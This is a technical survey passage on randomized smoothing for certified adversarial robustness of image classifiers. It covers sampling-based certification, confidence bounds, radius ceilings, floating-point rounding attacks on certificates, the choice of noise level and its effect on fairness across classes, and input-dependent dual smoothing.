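The order reverses as the vote becomes more lopsided. Uniform noise cannot certify more than γ, here 0.43, even for a unanimous vote, which led Lee and colleagues to call its radius inadequate. Yet uniform noise did best in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, who let the noise level vary. On CIFAR-10, their networks with uniform noise had a certified accuracy of 70% at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 51% at radius 1.5, compared with 61% and 24% for the best earlier results, which used Laplace noise. So the best choice of noise depends on both the formula and how well a network can classify images under each kind of noise.

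They also describe which noise is optimal for a given norm, in a sense they define. The noise's density should be constant on surfaces shaped like the norm's Wulff crystal, a concept from the physics of crystal growth. For the ℓ2 norm these surfaces are spheres, as they are for Gaussian noise.

When an attacker can change only a few values but by any amount, the attack is measured by the number of changed values, written ℓ0. For this case, Lee and colleagues use discrete noise that leaves each value unchanged with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other allowed values at random. Their method then gives a tight guarantee for up to a certain number of changed values.

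A better noise distribution will probably not help much against ℓ∞ attacks. Yang and colleagues proved that when the number of values $d$ is large, no smoothing scheme that relies only on label shares can certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order $\min(1,\,d^{1/p-1/2})$, even if the noise distribution varies from image to image. This limit is constant for ℓ2 but shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, because an ℓ2 radius of $R$ covers an ℓ∞ radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 covers the usual ℓ∞ budget. To reach that radius at σ = 0.25, all but about two in a trillion noisy copies would have to get the same label. At σ = 1, a share of 96% would be enough, but the base classifier would have to recognise images under noise with a standard deviation equal to the full range of pixel values.

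## Estimating the prediction and the radius by sampling

The smoothed classifier $g$ and its certified radius depend on exact vote shares. A defender can only estimate these by running noisy copies of the image through the base classifier $f$ and counting the labels, so any answer may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures that keep the probability of a wrong answer below a chosen level α, which they usually set to 0.001. PREDICT returns a label, and CERTIFY returns a label and a radius.

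### PREDICT

PREDICT takes an image, the noise level σ, a number of draws $n$ and the error level α.

1. Draw $n$ samples of noise, add each one to the image, and count how often $f$ returns each label.
2. Find the two labels with the most votes, and call their counts $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Compute the probability that $n_A+n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as $n_A$ to $n_B$.
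4. If this probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no label.

Step 3 is a two-sided binomial test. If the top two labels were equally common under noise, each of their votes would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a very uneven split would be unlikely. With α = 0.001 and 100 draws split between only two labels, 67 to 33 passes but 66 to 34 fails. With 1,000 draws the top label needs about 55.3% of the votes, and with 100,000 about 50.5%. The test ignores votes for other labels, so the top label can pass without a majority. For example, a label with 40 votes out of 100 passes easily if the runner-up has 12.

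At α = 0.001, the probability that PREDICT returns a label other than $g(x)$ is at most 0.1%. This error occurs only if a wrong label leads the count and its lead passes the test. Cohen and colleagues use a theorem by Hung and Fithian to show that a wrong leader passes with probability at most α. The guarantee covers only agreement with $g$, so if $g$ misclassifies a frog as a cat, returning "cat" does not count as an error.

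The guarantee also doesn't limit how often PREDICT abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. These were ordinary test images, and an attacker can raise the rate by altering an image so that the votes split more evenly between the top two classes.

### CERTIFY

CERTIFY needs a lower bound on the share of the winning label, and it has to find out which label that is. It uses separate draws for the two tasks:

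1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess, $\hat c_A$.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them get the label $\hat c_A$. Call this count $k$.
3. From $k$, $n$ = 100,000 and α, compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the true share of $\hat c_A$.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return $\hat c_A$ and the radius $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

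The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the share at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of exactly α:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\underline{p_A})\ge k\big)=\alpha.$$

If the true share were lower, a count this high would be even less likely. Whatever the true share is, the bound exceeds it with probability at most α. Statistics libraries compute the bound as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$.

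Step 2 needs new draws because the label that leads the first 100 draws probably leads partly by luck, so counting those draws again would make the estimate too high. If the guess in step 1 is wrong, CERTIFY almost always abstains, because a label other than $g(x)$ has a true share of at most one half, and its lower bound therefore exceeds one half with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues found 100 draws sufficient for the guess because $f$ tends to give most draws the same label.

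At α = 0.001, CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate, meaning a label and a radius within which $g$ does not always keep that label. This chance comes only from the defender's random sampling, and a correct certificate covers every perturbation inside the radius. The 0.1% applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 test images the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. The actual number may well be lower, because a radius computed from a slightly overestimated share can still be smaller than the true one. Because some certificates may be false, Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy. They derived a correction for false certificates but left it out of their main results because it made almost no difference at small α.

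If 99,000 of the 100,000 draws agree, the observed share is 0.99, with a standard error of √(0.99 × 0.01 / 100,000), or about 0.0003. The Clopper–Pearson bound is a little over three standard errors lower, at about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 2.29σ, which is 0.57 at σ = 0.25. A defender who knew that the true share was exactly 0.99 could certify 2.33σ, so sampling reduces the radius by less than 2%. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only slightly, to 2.27σ.

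### The ceiling on the radius

The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is the one for a unanimous vote. With $k=n$, the probability in the Clopper–Pearson condition is that of $n$ agreeing draws in a row, which is $\underline{p_A}^{\,n}$. Setting this equal to α gives

$$\underline{p_A}=\alpha^{1/n},\qquad R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

Even if $f$ returned the same label for every image, so that no perturbation could change the vote, CERTIFY would not return a radius above this ceiling. The table shows the ceiling at α = 0.001, next to the radius when 99% of the draws agree.

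| Draws | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.31σ | 4.35σ |

The largest radius that sampling can certify grows very slowly with the number of draws. Even if every draw returns the same class, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 draws, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, so a defender with σ = 0.25 would need about four trillion draws to cover it. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported, this would take about 19 years per image.

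The ceiling also explains why curves of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) certified 500 CIFAR-10 test images with a network smoothed at σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy was 47% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1, which is beyond the ceiling of 0.95. The zero results from the number of draws, and many of these images may be robust at radius 1.

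### One confidence bound instead of two

CERTIFY uses the simpler radius formula, which sets $p_B=1-p_A$, and so gives up the larger radius that a separate bound on the strongest rival's share would allow. If the winner has a share of 0.6 and the strongest rival only 0.1, the full formula gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.6)-\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\big)=\frac{\sigma}{2}(0.25+1.28)\approx 0.77\sigma,$$

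while CERTIFY, even with perfect knowledge of $p_A$, gives σΦ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.25σ.

Cohen and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that the votes $f$ doesn't give to the winner usually go to a single runner-up. The shortcut also reduces the radius only slightly when the vote is lopsided. With $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.005, it gives 2.33σ instead of the full formula's 2.45σ. A defender who estimates both shares must split the permitted error α between two bounds, which makes each looser. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) mentions this looseness as a drawback of methods that use the runner-up's share.

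### What certification costs

Running $f$ on the noisy copies takes nearly all the time. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or about 42 hours for the full test set at one noise level. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) also reports about 15 seconds, and Voráček and Hein measured 9.8 seconds on a different card. Prediction is much faster. On ImageNet, PREDICT with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate.

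The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer draws. A certificate from 10,000 draws is as reliable as one from 100,000, because the confidence bound loosens to account for the smaller sample. The only loss is a smaller certified radius, as the table shows. When 99% of the draws agree, the radius falls only slightly, from 2.29σ to 2.21σ. When all of them agree, it falls from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

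Chen and colleagues use this difference to choose a sample size for each image. They first take a pilot sample of 1,000 draws and compute a rough interval for $p_A$. They then use a table prepared in advance to find the smallest number of draws that keeps the expected loss of radius, relative to 100,000 draws, below a cap. Images with nearly unanimous votes get many draws, while images whose expected radius is already below the cap get none beyond the pilot sample.

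On CIFAR-10, a cap of 0.05 reduced the average number of draws to about 22,000, and a cap of 0.10 to between 11,000 and 15,000, depending on σ. For a fair comparison, a baseline divided the same total number of draws equally among the images. At σ = 0.25 and a cap of 0.05, the input-specific method raised the average certified radius from 0.483 to 0.492. Certified accuracy rose from 37.6% to 38.8% at radius 0.75 but fell from 52.0% to 49.4% at radius 0.5. The method therefore suits a defender who cares about large radii, but its gain over drawing fewer samples for every image is modest.

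Chen and colleagues' procedure also weakens the statistical guarantee slightly, because it includes the pilot draws in the final count, whereas CERTIFY discards the draws it used to guess the label. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the label and the sample size are fixed before counting begins, but here both depend on the pilot draws. The true error probability may therefore be somewhat above α. The effect is probably small, and a defender could remove it by leaving the 1,000 pilot draws out of the count.

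The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes another way to reduce the work of certification. When a defender modifies a certified network, Incremental Randomized Smoothing reuses information from the original network's certification so that the defender doesn't have to start again.

More radical methods replace the noisy runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the vote counts. This model is fast but has no formal guarantee, because the confidence bound applies to counts of real draws and a predicted count may be wrong by any amount.

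Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, approximates the effect of the noise with a formula. It has four steps:

1. Run $f$ once on the clean image, and treat all its layers except the last as a linear function near that image.
2. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise on the pixels produces roughly Gaussian noise on the network's raw scores for the labels. Compute the mean and covariance of those scores.
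3. Convert the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw many such lists, count how often the predicted label has the largest probability, and apply a Clopper–Pearson bound to this count.

The lists have only ten entries on CIFAR-10, so drawing them takes almost no computation. Lin and colleagues report that certification takes nearly ten times less computation than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and is up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They also say that the base classifier does not need training on noisy images.

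The weak point is the link between the Dirichlet distribution and the real votes. The confidence bound in step 4 covers the random error in drawing the lists but not the error from treating the network as linear, which drawing more lists doesn't reduce. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.25 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 13.9. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their certificates, but a certificate for $g$ needs a lower bound on the share of real noisy copies that $f$ labels correctly.

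They also report stronger certified robustness than standard smoothing, but I would treat that claim with caution. For a given network and noise level, 100,000 real draws already put the bound very close to the true share. A much larger radius from the same one-share formula would mean either that the method overestimates this share or that the certificate applies to a different classifier. Taking fewer draws seems to me the safer way to reduce computation for now, because the guarantee still holds.

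### When rounding makes a certificate false

The radius theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits and round the result of every addition. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. Voráček and Hein showed that these rounding errors, though small, can make the certificate completely wrong.

When a computer adds noise to a pixel value $a$, rounding removes some of the last digits, and which results are possible depends on $a$. The noisy value therefore carries a trace of the original one. To detect it, Voráček and Hein subtract $a$ from a noisy value $z$ and then add $a$ back:

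$$F_a(z)=1 \ \text{ if } (z\ominus a)\oplus a=z, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where the circles mark arithmetic with rounding. If $z$ came from adding noise to $a$, the two steps almost always return $z$ exactly. If $z$ came from another pixel value, they often return a slightly different number.

With $F_a$ as the base classifier for a single pixel, $a$ = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of $a$ got the label 1. Even a simpler, looser confidence bound than Clopper–Pearson gave a certified radius of 1.26. But only 46% of the noisy copies of the pixel value 0 got the label 1, so the smoothed classifier returns the label 0 for that value, which is only 0.82 from $a$ and well inside the certified radius.

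The failure is worse with images because there are 3,072 values to check. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that applies this test to every value of a given image. They then raised 512 randomly chosen values in each CIFAR-10 test image by 1/255, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.09. The share of the vote fell from almost 100% to at most 20%, although the certified radius at σ = 1 was 3.81, the highest possible. The proof of the radius theorem relies on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images. In floating-point arithmetic, these copies can consist of almost entirely different numbers, even where the exact distributions overlap heavily.

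Voráček and Hein constructed a two-class classifier for which the standard procedure certifies all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 3, although each has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could pass an audit by using such a classifier near the known test images and an ordinary network everywhere else.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacks models that were not built to fail. The attack finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest and moves the image by the full certified radius in that direction. It then searches many neighbouring floating-point values for one that changes the label while the computed length of the perturbation stays within the radius. This worked on about half of a set of random linear classifiers, whose certified radii should be exact. But the violations were tiny. In one MNIST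 example, the certified radius and the length of the successful perturbation differed only in the thirteenth decimal place.

Jin and colleagues also attacked a smoothed classifier for the handwritten digits 0 and 1, with success rates of up to 21% when the defender used 100 draws and up to 4.8% with 10,000. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suspect that the attack succeeded by chance. Jin and colleagues seem to have counted an attack as successful when a simple majority of the noisy copies got the wrong label, without testing whether the majority was statistically significant. They also tried 1,000 candidates per image, which made it more likely that at least one would succeed by chance. The success rate fell with more draws, which supports this explanation, since additional draws reduce sampling error but not rounding error.

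The two papers repair different parts of the calculation. Jin and colleagues replace each number with an interval guaranteed to contain the exact value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at every step. The defender reports the lower end of the interval for the radius. This reduced their attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero. For smoothing, intervals would make the calculation of σΦ⁻¹ safe, but using them only there would not remove the traces that rounding leaves in the noisy images.

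Voráček and Hein remove these traces by rounding every noisy value to a multiple of 1/255 before passing it to $f$. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds its input first. Rounding after an ordinary addition would still leave small errors from the addition and the noise generator, so they draw the rounded noise directly by comparing random 64-bit integers with a list of thresholds computed in advance to very high precision. If a draw is too close to a threshold to be certain, the defender can count it as a vote against the label. The only remaining assumption is that the random bits are fair, and they recommend a cryptographically secure generator to produce them.

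The repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6 in the single-pixel example, safely below 0.82. The repair changes very little for normally trained networks. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images was 60.0%, compared with 60.2% for the standard procedure. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds with the same noise for all images, and to 31.7 seconds with new noise for each one. Reusing the noise leaves the 0.1% error probability for each image unchanged, but an unlucky set of draws can then produce false certificates for many images at once.

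## Choosing the noise level

A defender normally fixes the noise level $\sigma$ before training and uses it for every image. A larger $\sigma$ increases the certified radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, for a given $p_A$, but it also hides more of the object, which lowers $p_A$.

Solving the formula for the vote gives the share that a radius $r$ requires:

$$p_A=\Phi\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the correct label to win 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.50 and 69% at σ = 1.00. At σ = 0.12 it requires 99.998%, a share too high to confirm with 100,000 draws.

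The base classifier has to reach these shares on very noisy images. The typical ℓ2 norm of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is about 14 at σ = 0.25 and 55.4 at σ = 1.00, the same as the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

Which effect is larger depends on the shape of the regions that the base classifier assigns to each label. For a linear classifier the two effects cancel exactly, since the certified radius is the distance to the boundary for any σ. More noise helps if an image lies in a small pocket of a wrong label, because most of the noisy copies land outside the pocket, and it hurts for the same reason if the correct label's region is small.

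### Certified accuracy at four noise levels

Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer network at each of four noise levels σ and certified each network on the full CIFAR-10 test set at the σ used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the best value at each radius in bold. The last column gives the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noise draws, which is reached when the network predicts the same class for every draw.

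| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | **83** | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77 | **61** | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | **43** | **32** | **22** | 14 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | **22** | **17** | **14** | 3.81 |

The best σ rises with the radius and is roughly equal to it, but some of the differences between noise levels are very small. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.50 is only one point ahead of σ = 0.25, and it is 11 points less accurate on clean images. A defender who cares mainly about radius 0.5 would probably do better with σ = 0.25.

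Each doubling of σ doubles the radius that a given vote share certifies, but far fewer images reach that share. The required share depends only on $r/\sigma$, so the table shows the second effect when we compare radii that are the same multiple of σ. At $r=\sigma$, the correct label needs 84% of the vote, and 61% of the images reach this share at σ = 0.25, 43% at σ = 0.50 and 22% at σ = 1.00. At $r=2\sigma$, the label needs 97.7% of the vote, and the proportion of images that reach this share falls from 42% at σ = 0.25 to 22% at σ = 0.50.

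Each zero in the table marks a radius above the ceiling for that σ. The curves for the two larger noise levels drop to zero at radii larger than those in the table. Extra draws raise the ceiling very slowly, so a larger σ is the only practical way to certify much larger radii.

### Some classes lose more than others

A larger σ reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others, which average accuracy doesn't show. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at noise levels from 0.12 to 3.00 and measured the accuracy for each class. They also computed the average certified radius both over all test images, counting the radius as zero for misclassified ones, and over only the correctly classified images.

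| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The gap between the best and worst classes doubles from about 26 points at σ = 0.12 to about 52 at σ = 1.00. Cat is the worst class at both levels, while the best is automobile at 0.12 and ship at 1.00. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calls this a serious fairness issue that researchers have to address before smoothing is fully usable in practice.

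The mean radius over all images peaks between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, then declines because the larger radii no longer make up for the growing number of misclassified images. The values in the last column keep rising with σ, so they aren't enough on their own to choose the noise level.

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the uneven losses to the geometry of the decision regions. Suppose that the base classifier gives some label only inside a ball of radius ρ. Even if an image lies at the centre of the ball, its noisy copies lie about σ√d away, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Once σ√d exceeds ρ, most of these copies fall outside the ball. With only two labels, the ball's label then loses the vote even at the centre, and its region disappears from the smoothed classifier. With $c$ labels a region can survive on a smaller share of the vote, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that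 it vanishes whenever

$$\sigma>\rho\sqrt{\frac{c}{d}}.$$

A region can also extend to infinity and still be narrow, like a cone. Such a region doesn't vanish, but its tip recedes by a distance proportional to σ. On CIFAR-10, strong enough noise does this to any region that fits inside a cone with a half-angle below about 83°, which is almost a half-space. The lost space goes to labels with wider regions, so their classes are less affected.

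From these results, Mohapatra and colleagues derived a limit on σ. Every image with d values between 0 and 1 lies inside a ball of radius √d/2 around a uniform mid-grey image. If a label's region lies entirely inside this ball, no image with that label can be certified once σ reaches 0.708, however many pixels there are. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, the exact limit is close to 0.5.

Yet the network of Cohen and colleagues certified 14% of the test images at radius 1.5 with σ = 1.00, so the regions where it assigns those labels must extend far outside the ball. Training on noisy images plausibly explains this, since at σ = 1.00 nearly all of those images lie outside the ball and the network learns to label them anyway. The limit is therefore more a warning about networks trained on clean images than a general bound on σ.

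The imbalance is much worse when the network is trained without noise. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such a network at σ = 0.50, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had zero accuracy, while one class had 98%. Presumably the network gave nearly every noisy image that one label.

Training with noise enlarges the compact regions but doesn't fully restore the balance. At σ = 1.00, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 22% to 28%. With fifty copies, accuracy on that class was only 3%.

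### Why larger images tolerate more noise

The certified ℓ2 radius doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so a given radius corresponds to a smaller change per pixel in a larger image. Cohen and colleagues argue that a larger σ can offset this, since larger images tolerate more noise. In their example, noise with σ = 0.5 makes a hummingbird hard to recognise at 56 × 56 pixels but leaves it easy to recognise at 224 × 224.

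They make this argument exact with a simple construction. Take a smoothed classifier for small images and build one for images with twice the width and height:

1. Add noise with standard deviation 2σ to the large image.
2. Average each 2 × 2 square of pixels, which gives a small image. The average of four independent noise values has half their standard deviation, so the noise is now σ.
3. Pass the small image to the original base classifier.

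The votes are the same as for the small image, but the radius formula uses a noise level of 2σ, so the certified radius doubles.

The larger image has four times as many values, so changing every value by the same amount produces twice the ℓ2 norm. The doubled radius therefore protects against the same change per pixel as before, and the guarantee is no stronger in this sense.

The ImageNet results are consistent with the idea that larger images tolerate more noise. At σ = 0.50, Cohen and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 57% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, compared with 66% on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 37% on ImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-10. The datasets differ in more than resolution, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

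### Dimension and norms above ℓ2

For ℓp norms with $p$ above 2, the number of values does enter the guarantee. These norms give less weight than ℓ2 to a change spread over many values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the extreme case. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, write the ℓp radius that Gaussian noise certifies as

$$r_p=\frac{\sigma}{2\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

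The certified ℓ2 radius does not depend on the input dimension $d$, while the certified ℓ∞ radius scales as 1/√d. The general limit that Yang and colleagues proved depends on $d$ in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit of this kind with explicit constants, for noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all $d$ values in an image. Independent noise mostly cancels in this sum, which varies by only about σ√d. An attacker who adds $t$ to every value shifts the sum by $td$. This shift exceeds the noise once $t$ is larger than about σ/√d, so a tiny change to every value can reverse the vote.

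The exact bound, for $p_A$ of at least one half, is

$$r_p\le\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.7/255. Changing the noise distribution could at most triple this radius, to about 8.1/255. Some distributions are far worse. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation cannot certify even an ℓ2 radius of 0.016, whatever the values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, while Gaussian noise certifies 0.58 in this example.

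A different noise distribution might still help if networks stayed accurate at higher levels of it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a family of distributions that includes Laplace, Gaussian and nearly uniform noise. At a fixed standard deviation, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on how often the base classifier returned the correct label.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) removed the assumption of independence. They proved that, for a given gap between the top two labels, any noise that guarantees an ℓp radius ε for every base classifier must have a variance of order at least $d^{\,1-2/p}\varepsilon^2$ in 99% of the values. For ℓ∞, the standard deviation must therefore grow at least as fast as ε√d. Since pixel values have a fixed range, they conclude that the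 noise must overwhelm the image once d is large enough.

That conclusion depends on where the extra dimensions come from. If an image has four times as many values only because its resolution is higher, the required standard deviation doubles, but by Cohen and colleagues' averaging argument, the noise that the image can tolerate also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The theorem limits smoothing more when the extra values carry new detail that the classifier needs, because averaging would destroy that detail. Either way, higher resolution alone doesn't close the gap between the ℓ∞ radii that smoothing certifies on CIFAR-10 and the usual budget of 8/255.

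Some work extends the warning to ℓ2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues that limits the ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball holding roughly a share $p_A$ of the noise. It concludes that the certified radius shrinks as $d$ grows. For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, however, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ. The bound shrinks with dimension only if the length of the noise vector grows more slowly than √d.

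### Noise levels that vary by image

No single σ is best at every radius, so choosing one for each image would be useful. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) found that the σ that gives an image its largest certified radius varies widely across the CIFAR-10 test set.

The radius theorem compares noisy copies of the original image with those of the attacked image, and assumes the same σ for both. If σ depends on the image, an attacker can change σ by changing the image. A certificate computed at σ = 0.25 does not apply if the defender uses σ = 0.50 on the attacked image.

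Even small changes in σ matter in high dimensions. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 13.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.18. Raising σ by 5% increases the typical length to about 14.6. Length alone is enough to tell the two noise levels apart about 97% of the time, so a worst-case base classifier could give them different labels. Sun and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* for the conclusion that a Neyman–Pearson proof cannot let σ vary much.

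Earlier methods avoided the problem by dividing image space into balls, each with its own fixed σ. They created and stored these balls as test images arrived, so the answer for one image could depend on the images before it, and the defender couldn't process images in parallel.

Sun and colleagues require only that σ stay constant near the image in question. If σ is the same everywhere within distance $R_\sigma$ of $x$, and the ordinary theorem gives a radius $R_c$ for that σ, the label cannot change within

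$$R=\min(R_\sigma,R_c).$$

The attacker cannot change σ inside this smaller ball, so the classifier there is an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed noise, regardless of how σ varies outside the ball.

To obtain $R_\sigma$, they treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooth it too. A second network, the estimator, takes a noisy image and returns one of three noise levels, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00, in place of a class such as "cat". Certification then has three steps:

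1. Run CERTIFY on the estimator, always with noise of standard deviation 1.00. This gives a noise level for the image and the radius $R_\sigma$ within which that choice stays the same.
2. Run CERTIFY on the image classifier at the chosen noise level. This gives a label and the radius $R_c$.
3. Return the label with the smaller of the two radii.

Each run may fail with probability α/2, so the total probability of a false certificate is still at most α. The stricter test lowers $R_c$ only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 draws, an observed share of 0.99 and σ = 1.00.

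To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first compute the approximate radius of each training image at all three levels, using 100 draws per level. The training targets give partial credit for levels that come close to the best radius. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a wrong choice lowers the radius by only 0.1, but if they are 0, 1.6 and 0, it lowers the radius from 1.6 to 0. Sun and colleagues then fine-tune the image classifier on the noise levels that the estimator chooses.

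The table compares this method with fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image. All figures are percentages for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 draws. The fixed-noise rows use a model that removes noise before a pretrained classifier labels the image, so their accuracies are mostly higher than those of Cohen and colleagues.

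| Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius shown except zero. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, or about six percentage points each. Dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds to certify each image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and 20.2 for Multiscale.

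A fixed σ of 0.50 gives higher accuracy than dual smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even though the fixed-noise classifier was not fine-tuned. Dual smoothing is more accurate only at radii above 1.6, the largest that σ = 0.50 can certify with 10,000 draws. It beats σ = 1.00 at every radius. Dual smoothing therefore suits a defender who wants some certificates at large radii without losing as much accuracy at small ones. For a single target radius of up to about 1.25, a well-chosen fixed σ still seems better.

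Part of the reason may be that the estimator faces the same trade-off as the classifier. It has to work under noise of 1.00, because less noise would limit $R_\sigma$, but noise at that level hides most of the image. The set of candidate levels also matters. In a version without fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues allowed only 0.25 and 0.50. Clean accuracy was 78.4%. Certified accuracy was 48.4% at radius 0.5 and 11.6% at 1.5, close to the results for fixed noise at 0.50, but this version cannot certify anything at radius 1.75.

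A similar error can occur with a fixed σ if the defender discards some of the votes. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) consider a classifier that ignores noisy copies on which the network's confidence is low. The share of copies it keeps can vary with the image, so the theorem doesn't apply to percentages of the remaining votes. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the leading label has 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total and using the full formula with both labels' shares gives the correct radius of 0.10.

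## Training a classifier that works under noise

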